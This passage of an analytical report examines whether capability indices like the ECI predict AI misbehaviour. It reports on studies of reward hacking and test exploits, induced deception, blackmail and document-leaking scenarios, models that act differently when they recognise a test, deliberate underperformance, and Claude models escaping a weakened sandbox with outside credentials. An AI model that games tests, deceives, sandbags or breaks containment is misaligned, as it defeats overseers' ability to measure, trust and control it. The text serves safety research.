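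Rates of induced deception in tool use and in coding are also only weakly correlated across the nine models, with a rank correlation of −0.13. Two quantities that both closely follow an index must also follow each other, so no index could have had a rank correlation above 0.66 with both rates in the same direction in these models. Unlike benchmark scores, deception rates do not seem to rise and fall together, although nine models leave considerable uncertainty.

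### Cheating on tests

A model hacks a reward when it gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, for example by writing a program that only returns the expected answers. Studies of reward hacking often find less of it in more capable models, but they partly measure skill.

*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and some visible tests, then checks their programs with hidden tests of realistic use. It measures reward hacking as the gap between the visible and hidden results. This gap shrank as models' MMLU scores rose, although even the strongest models still had one. A weak model can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones through lack of skill, so the trend is not clear evidence about models' propensity to reward hack.

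*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests for specific exploits by tool-using agents. It reports both success and cheating rates for five models.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

Taken alone, these rows suggest that capable models cheat less, but they omit the highest rate in the study, which was 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made that model by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that DeepSeek-V3 itself cheated in only 0.6% of cases, so the rate was 23 times higher within one model family after a change in training, while the five models in the table all stayed below 1%. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale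 from such comparisons, because the studies differ in what counts as an exploit and in how easily a model can inspect the tests.

*EvilGenie* (2025) plots hacking rates on programming problems against the share of problems each model solves. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some solutions that the problem statement seems to allow. The researchers could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer.

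A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model cheats only when it cannot solve a task honestly and has found an exploit. The chance that it then uses the exploit is 50% in every column.

| | Weak model | Medium model | Strong model | Strong model, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot solve the task honestly | 80% | 40% | 5% | 60% |
| Finds an exploit | 5% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
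| Uses the exploit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Observed cheating | 2% | 10% | 2% | 29% |

The observed rate of misbehaviour rises and then falls as capability increases, even though willingness stays the same. Testing only the weak and medium models would show a positive correlation, while testing only the medium and strong models would show a negative one. A threshold based on the falling part of the curve would look safe until users gave the strong model harder tasks.

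*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some support for the second row of the table. It tests models in 21 text games with four kinds of planted loopholes and finds that they more often use the loopholes that are easier to discover. It also reports that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another, even for loopholes of the same kind. If so, a single propensity number per model would be as crude as a single capability number, and probably cruder.

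### Harmful actions

*PropensityBench* (2025) scores models on risky behaviour in biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and self-proliferation, and compares the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation between capability and safety was about 0.10. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the highest scores for risky behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored much lower for risky behaviour than most models rated above it.

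Arena ratings measure capability imperfectly, which could hide part of a real relationship between capability and safety. In the 2024 data, the ratings correlated at only 0.62 with PC1. If safety is related to the ratings only through PC1, a correlation of 0.10 between safety and the ratings implies a correlation of about 0.16 between safety and PC1. PC1 would still explain less than 3% of the variation in safety.

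In newer models, the rates of misbehaviour may be too low to correlate with capability. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort and GPT-5.5 at both settings tested showed no risky behaviour on any of ten PropensityBench conditions. On a test in which an agent can resort to blackmail, leak documents or let a person die, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and the small GPT-5.4 nano all scored zero in 480 runs (24 conditions with 20 runs each), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Because a flagship and a small model both scored zero, these data can't show how misbehaviour varies with capability.

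Those zeros do not extend to other kinds of misbehaviour. At a higher reasoning effort, the same Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% to 79% of the induced tasks in *DECEPEVAL*.

#### How circumstances change behaviour

The rate of misbehaviour also depends on how hard the tester tries to provoke it. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from AISI, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no misbehaviour in their first test environments and had to change them until some appeared. They argue for measuring how a change in circumstances alters the rate, instead of the rate itself.

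The researchers tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, where a model could, for example, suppress a message recommending that the company stop using it. They randomly varied 12 features of each scene, including six strategic ones, such as a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals, and six non-strategic ones, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. They then used a logistic regression on more than 600,000 samples to estimate how each feature affected the odds of misbehaviour.

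The strategic and non-strategic features had about equal influence. The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, and the influence of the strategic features neither rose nor fell in the stronger groups. The most consistent trend was that more capable models reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals, although models varied considerably and each group contained only five or six.

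If that trend is real, a forecast based on a single curve would miss it. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of runs without a goal conflict, and a conflict raises the rate to 2% for the weaker model and 4% for the stronger one. An index could then help predict how much a conflict raises the rate, even though it doesn't help predict the baseline rate.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities on scales much like those that Zhou and colleagues built for abilities. For most models, adding propensities to a predictor based on capability demands raised its AUROC by only 0.02 or 0.03. Capability is plausibly the main predictor of how a model answers ordinary test questions, but that doesn't show it is also the main predictor of blackmail or sabotage. Prompts that encouraged a tendency such as introversion also reliably shifted the measured propensity, with correlations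 of at least 0.9 in most cases. A capability index doesn't account for what the user or the system prompt has asked for.

### Capability as an upper limit

A defender of the index can accept all of this and still find a use for it. A model cannot succeed at something it is unable to do, so capability may limit misbehaviour even where it does not set the rate. If a is the chance that a model attempts a harmful act and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then:

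rate of successful harm = a × s ≤ s

Since a is at most 1, the rate can't exceed s. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts at a network attack, the rate is at most 1% per run, whatever the model's propensity to attack. This is a strong argument because an index has some chance of predicting s. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, for example, completed none of the full attacks in CyScenarioBench. Their propensity to attack hardly matters for that harm, as long as no better scaffold changes the result.

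The studies of misbehaviour contain hints that low capability can limit how much misbehaviour a model shows. The honesty tests can count a model as lying only if it has a consistent belief to contradict. Models exploit loopholes less often when the loopholes are harder to find. Meta's Llama 3.2 still tended not to answer beyond its knowledge when prompts encouraged it to, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* could not determine whether the model was resisting the prompts or was too weak to follow them.

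The limit becomes less useful as models improve. If s is 90%, the rate of successful harm could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, which is too wide a range to set a rule by. Two frontier models with the same s could differ as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 do in neutral workflows. The index would then justify testing propensity in both, but not treating either as safe or dangerous.

Many harmful acts also need very little skill. Any current model can easily write "completed" in a status report after a failed check, so s is close to 1 and the limit doesn't help. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more deceptive than Claude Opus 5 in induced tool use (67% against 36%). A cheap model that handles customer records could do this kind of damage long before it reached a threshold set for network attacks.

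A low limit on the success rate per run can also allow a lot of harm over many runs. If a model succeeds in at most 1% of attempts and users run it 10,000 times on tasks that give it the opportunity, the limit allows up to 100 successes. The limit is therefore most useful for harms that need rare skill and have few opportunities, such as taking over a well-defended network.

### Models that recognise tests

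Measured rates of misbehaviour may be too low if a model can tell when it is being tested. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" in their prompts because such details can make a scene look like a test in which nobody will be deceived. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The measured rate is 8% if it recognises 20% of the tests and 2% if it recognises 80%.

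Recognising a test is an ability, so it probably improves with general capability. Five models with the same true misbehaviour rate of 10% could then show measured rates that fall steadily as the index rises. A curve fitted to those rates would make more capable models look safer, and its predictions would be least accurate for the most capable model.

A result from Xu and colleagues is consistent with this worry. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 59% of cases when they gave it a single incentive to do so. When they added pressure, a conflict of goals and an opportunity to the same tasks, deception fell to 19% and refusals rose from 24% to 57%. Many of the transcripts contained safety warnings, which suggests that the manipulation had become obvious. Extreme test scenarios may therefore produce less misbehaviour than realistic ones. However, the experiment covered only one model and added the inducements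 in one fixed order. Refusing an obvious manipulation is also different from behaving well because of a suspected test.

The same problem could undermine the upper limit. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers prompted or fine-tuned models to underperform on chosen tasks. If a model can complete an attack in 60% of attempts but succeeds in only 5% during testing, an analyst would cap the rate of successful harm at 5% instead of 60%. A general index computed from ordinary benchmarks might expose the discrepancy, because the model's score on attack tasks would be unexpectedly low for its index. But a model that was weak at security work, or that its developer had trained to refuse, would show the same pattern.

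## Turning an index value into a risk estimate

To anchor a risk estimate, an index has to meet five conditions. It has to rank models in the right order for the risk in question. A given value has to imply the same risk in every model family. Models with the same value need similar rates, because scatter among them carries over into the forecast. The relationship between index and risk has to hold beyond the models already tested, since the next flagship will usually score above all of them. The units also have to stay the same, so that a value of 160 represents the same capability next year as it does today.

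A change in units, or a curve that bends just beyond the range of the data, is a worse problem than scatter because it makes a forecast wrong without making it look uncertain. Scatter widens the forecast, but the analyst can measure and report it.

### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose testers find a misbehaviour rate of 2% at an index of 140 and 4% at 150, and an analyst wants to estimate the rate for a new model with an index of 167.

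A logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the rate. The two measurements become:

- at 140: ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89
- at 150: ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −3.18

The log-odds rise by 0.71 over ten points, or 0.071 per point. The new model is 17 points above 150, so its log-odds are −3.18 + 17 × 0.071 = −1.97, which is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.97), or about 12%.

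Models with the same index will misbehave at different rates. If their log-odds are normally distributed around the line with a standard deviation of 0.8, 90% of them will lie within 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.32, of the line. Where the line is at −1.96, that interval runs from −3.28 to −0.65, which corresponds to rates of about 4% to 34%.

The average rate over that range is about 15%, higher than the 12% in the middle, because a rate of 12% can rise further than it can fall. An analyst who multiplies a rate by a number of users should use the average. More scatter therefore raises the expected harm even when the line stays the same.

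This interval treats the line as known, and two models can't establish a line. Each of them also deviates from it by a typical 0.8. If n models have a mean index of x̄, the standard deviation of a forecast at index x is:

0.8 × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' index values and x̄. The table gives the 90% interval at 167 for different sets of models, assuming that each set produces the same line and that the analyst knows the scatter is 0.8.

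| Models behind the line | Interval for the new model |
|---|---|
| Line known exactly | 4% to 34% |
| 11 models spread evenly from 120 to 150 | 2% to 49% |
| 11 models spread evenly from 140 to 150 | 0.6% to 75% |
| 2 models, at 140 and 150 | 0.2% to 92% |

Eleven models bunched near the frontier give a much worse forecast than eleven spread over 30 points, so testing older and weaker models is an easy way to improve predictions for stronger ones. Uncertainty about the new model's index value matters much less here. An error of 3 points shifts the log-odds by only 0.21, and including it would raise the upper end of the first interval by less than a percentage point.

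### What family differences add

The example so far assumes that developers don't matter. Suppose instead that each developer's model family has an offset that moves all its models up or down together, and that these offsets also have a standard deviation of 0.8. The total standard deviation for a model from a new family is then √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13, and the interval widens from 4%–34% to 2%–47%, not counting uncertainty in the line. Testing more models from the same developers doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the offsets, because models in the same family share one offset.

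The offset can change quickly within a model family. If it were stable, one measurement of the family's previous model would remove most of the problem. Anthropic tested recent Claude models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

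That is a fall of 3.0 in log-odds within one line of models in about five months, while the models became more capable. The analyst in the invented example would have forecast a rise. Part of the fall may not be real, since Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Two models of similar ability differed widely in how often they left the sandbox. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, a gap of 2.1 in log-odds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the test report published with the model, rates its ability in AI research at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1. The gap is larger between the deception rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in neutral long workflows, which were 1.5% and 58.3%, or 4.5 apart in log-odds. If the standard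 deviation of models around the index's prediction were really 0.8, the difference between two models with the same index value would have a standard deviation of 1.13, and a gap of 4.5 would be about four standard deviations.

The assumption looks more reasonable for an ability than for a misbehaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic reported index values of 161.3 for Mythos 5 and 162.1 for Opus 5, which it called statistically indistinguishable. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for 41 browser vulnerabilities, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. Each model had five tries per vulnerability in each of two set-ups, so they succeeded in 32% and 24% of attempts, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds. One pair of models is weak evidence, and the general index did not reflect Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability. Still, an analyst who used the scatter around a capability curve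 to set the interval for a misbehaviour curve would probably make it far too narrow.

### Whether index points are evenly spaced

A standing objection to capability indices is that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale with evenly spaced units. Celsius is an interval scale because warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another, but the formula used to calculate the index determines the size of the gap.

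In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the spacing between index values. It treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. The ECI assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch, and small changes to that assumption change the spacing a lot. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect model scores 90%. One model scores 45% and another 88%. The plain logistic curve and a curve with its ceiling at 90% rank the two models in the same order, but the first puts them 2.2 units apart and the second puts them 3.8 units apart, because 88% is close to that ceiling.

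thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog commentary on Anthropic's newest system card, offers a rule of thumb that five points on Anthropic's version of the index roughly double the chance of success at a given task. The formula supports a weaker claim, that five points multiply the odds of success by e^(5α), where α is the benchmark's slope. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives on its own scale, this multiplier is 1.5 for WeirdML and 2.9 for ARC-AGI. Doubling is therefore a fair middle value for the odds, but the chance itself can double only where it starts low.

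A risk analyst doesn't need the index to have evenly spaced units, because a regression can estimate how the rate varies with the index. If the scale is stretched somewhere, the fitted curve will be flatter there, and the predictions will be the same. Doctors similarly predict heart disease from cholesterol without claiming that each extra unit adds the same risk.

The reply works only where there are data. In the invented example, no measured model scores above 150. Suppose the formula exaggerates gains above that level, so that each point there represents half as much capability as a point below it. The new model's 167 is then equivalent to 158.5, and the same line forecasts 7%. If the formula instead understates the gains, and each point represents one and a half times as much, the new model is at 175.5 and the forecast is 20%. The measurements at 140 and 150 fit all three versions equally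 well, so a regression on them cannot show which is right.

The shape of the risk curve raises the same difficulty. Each curve in this table passes through 2% at 140 and 4% at 150.

| Curve | At 145 | At 167 | At 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the rate | 3.0% | 7% | 10% |
| Normal curve (probit) | 2.9% | 11% | 20% |
| Logistic | 2.8% | 12% | 26% |
| Doubling every 10 points | 2.8% | 13% | 32% |

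Within the range of the data, the curves differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, too little for any practical test to distinguish them. At 180, the highest forecast is three times the lowest. The frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year, so 167 is roughly 15 months beyond 150, and 180 is just over two years beyond it. For a forecast about a year ahead, the scatter between models probably matters more than the choice of curve. Two or three years ahead, the choice of curve strongly affects the forecast, and a standard prediction interval doesn't account for it.

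### Fixed thresholds and refitted scores

Refits can shift a model's published score between editions, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.3 in one edition of the ECI and 161.7 in another. On the invented risk curve, that 0.4-point difference changes the odds of misbehaviour by only about 3%. But a rule requiring extra safeguards at scores of 161.5 or above would apply to the model under one edition but not the other.

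Anthropic's internal values have moved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts Mythos 5 at 159.5, down from 161.3 in July, and Opus 5 at 160.7, down from 162.1. Over the same period, the number of benchmarks behind the scores grew from 67 to 97 for Mythos 5 and from 40 to 64 for Opus 5. With a threshold of 160, Mythos 5 would have needed the safeguards in July but not in September. The shifts are well within Anthropic's error bars, as the company notes, but a simple cut-off doesn't account for error bars.

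Refitting the index affects scores above the upper anchor the most. Suppose a refit widens the unscaled gap between Epoch AI's two anchor models by 10% and changes nothing else. A model at 162 would fall to 150 + 12 / 1.1 = 160.9, and one at 170 would fall to 168.2, even though there is no new evidence about either model.

Anchors can also be assigned to the wrong model by accident. The lower anchor is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name shared by a June 2024 model and its October upgrade. In the first edition of its internal index, Anthropic set the upgrade to 130 instead of the original, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out, and corrected the mistake in its next card. Epoch AI's early table had the two versions 3.6 points apart, or about three months of progress.

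One workable repair is to define the threshold by a reference model, so that the rule covers any model at or above Opus 5 in the current edition, whatever its score. Another is to apply the rule when the upper end of a model's interval crosses the threshold. For Mythos 5 that end was 165.4 in July and 165.5 in September, so the rule would have treated it the same way both times. This version would also cover poorly tested models early, which seems right, and give developers a reason to run more benchmarks. The most consistent option is to refit the risk curve with every edition and set the limit on the predicted rate, but the regulator would then need the misbehaviour data as well as the index.

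### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has used an index of this kind, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in its system cards since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says the AECI copies Epoch AI's IRT method but fits it to a larger score matrix of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Different settings of one model count as separate models. Few benchmarks and models appear in both the internal and the public data, so the two are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ECI values.

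#### The test for a change of trend

Anthropic uses the index to look for a change in how fast capability is growing, and does not convert it into a rate of harm. It takes each of its own models at its best setting, keeps only those that set a new record, and fits two straight lines to their index values over time, with the lines meeting at a chosen model. It then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that capability has grown twice as fast since that model as before it.

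For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three meeting points, and the online note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* transcribes the slopes from its chart.

| Lines meet at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The choice of breakpoint barely changes the earlier slope, but the later slope more than doubles when the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview is then the only model after it.

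Unlike a raw index value, a ratio of slopes stays the same when the zero point moves or the size of the unit changes, so the mistake with the anchor did not affect it. But the ratio requires evenly spaced units. If the formula stretched the scale by half above 150, steady progress of 14 points a year would look like 21 once models passed that level, and the test would wrongly show a 1.5-fold acceleration.

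Anthropic addressed part of this by removing groups of benchmarks and of models to see how far the ratio moved. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Most of its benchmarks were also too easy for the model, so few were useful for measuring it.

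The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic computes them from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the refits overlap heavily. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data shows only about half the variation that a fresh set of benchmarks would produce. The index is more complicated than an average, but unless Anthropic corrects for the overlap, its intervals probably understate how much the choice of benchmarks matters. thezvi, by contrast, thinks the measurements have much less error in practice than the official bars suggest.

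#### How the index enters the judgement

The risk here is that AI starts to speed up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules for severe risks, sets a threshold that a model can reach in two ways. Either the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because the research is being automated. The index is relevant only to the second, for which Anthropic's test is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI.

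For Mythos Preview, the ratio was close to or above 2 for all three meeting points, but Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, partly because it had traced the gains, through interviews with the staff involved, to human research done without much help from AI. The slope also reflects the models that helped to build Mythos Preview, so it can't measure what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. In addition, the model's research contributions turned out, on inspection, to be smaller than early claims had suggested.

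The remaining reason is that research speeds up by less than staff productivity does, because it also depends on computing power. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic put the overall speedup below 2. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain makes it only about 1.3 times as fast. METR later suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains, which would make the speedup smaller still.

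The index therefore raised a question that people inside Anthropic answered with evidence outsiders mostly can't check, as the company itself says of the interviews. It also says the most significant factor in its answer was its staff's daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

The ranking is uncertain too, even for the ability this threshold concerns. On CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses real faults that Anthropic's engineers had solved, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 despite having a higher AECI (162.0 against 160.7). Anthropic suspects a quirk of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations on the same budget.

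#### A jump or a new slope

Anthropic has since changed its reading of the trend. In September, with Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 (interval 158.2 to 169.0), it concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that raised the whole trend line without making it steeper. It reversed that conclusion with its latest models, released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). thezvi quotes the new card as finding the scores "now better modeled by a change of slope". He reports an estimated acceleration of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and an acceleration of 2 times or more in 32 of the 100 refits.

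The September data could not show whether the index had jumped once or begun growing faster, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose the index had been growing 14 points a year. After a single 6-point jump in April, every later model would be 6 points above the old trend. If growth had instead doubled from the start of 2026, a model released on 1 September would be about 9 points above the old trend, and one released on 9 November about 12. The two explanations differ by 3 points in September, and the interval for Mythos 5.1 was almost 11 points wide.

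thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold, since an interval that includes 2 can't rule out a doubling. He also cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate concerns a later internal model, so it is weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2 than it first appears. The day after the release, by his account, Anthropic disclosed in an S-1, the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. Its grounds were what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, because the policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration.

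His broader complaint is that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges by feel, without saying beforehand which result would change its mind. An index could help, because a company can publish a cut-off before it has the score. But the company would also have to decide in advance how to treat the interval around the estimate. With an estimate of 1.88 and a cut-off of 2, the decision still depended on that choice.

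#### How far this is from a risk number

None of this produces a probability of harm. Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words such as "low" or "very low", and for biological weapons it bases them on red teaming by specialists, trials of how much the model helps people, and a tabletop exercise. The task lengths that METR and AISI publish also measure ability rather than harm.

The regression in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* is the most similar to the worked forecast, but it predicts one capability from others. A risk estimate would still need a link from task length to harm.
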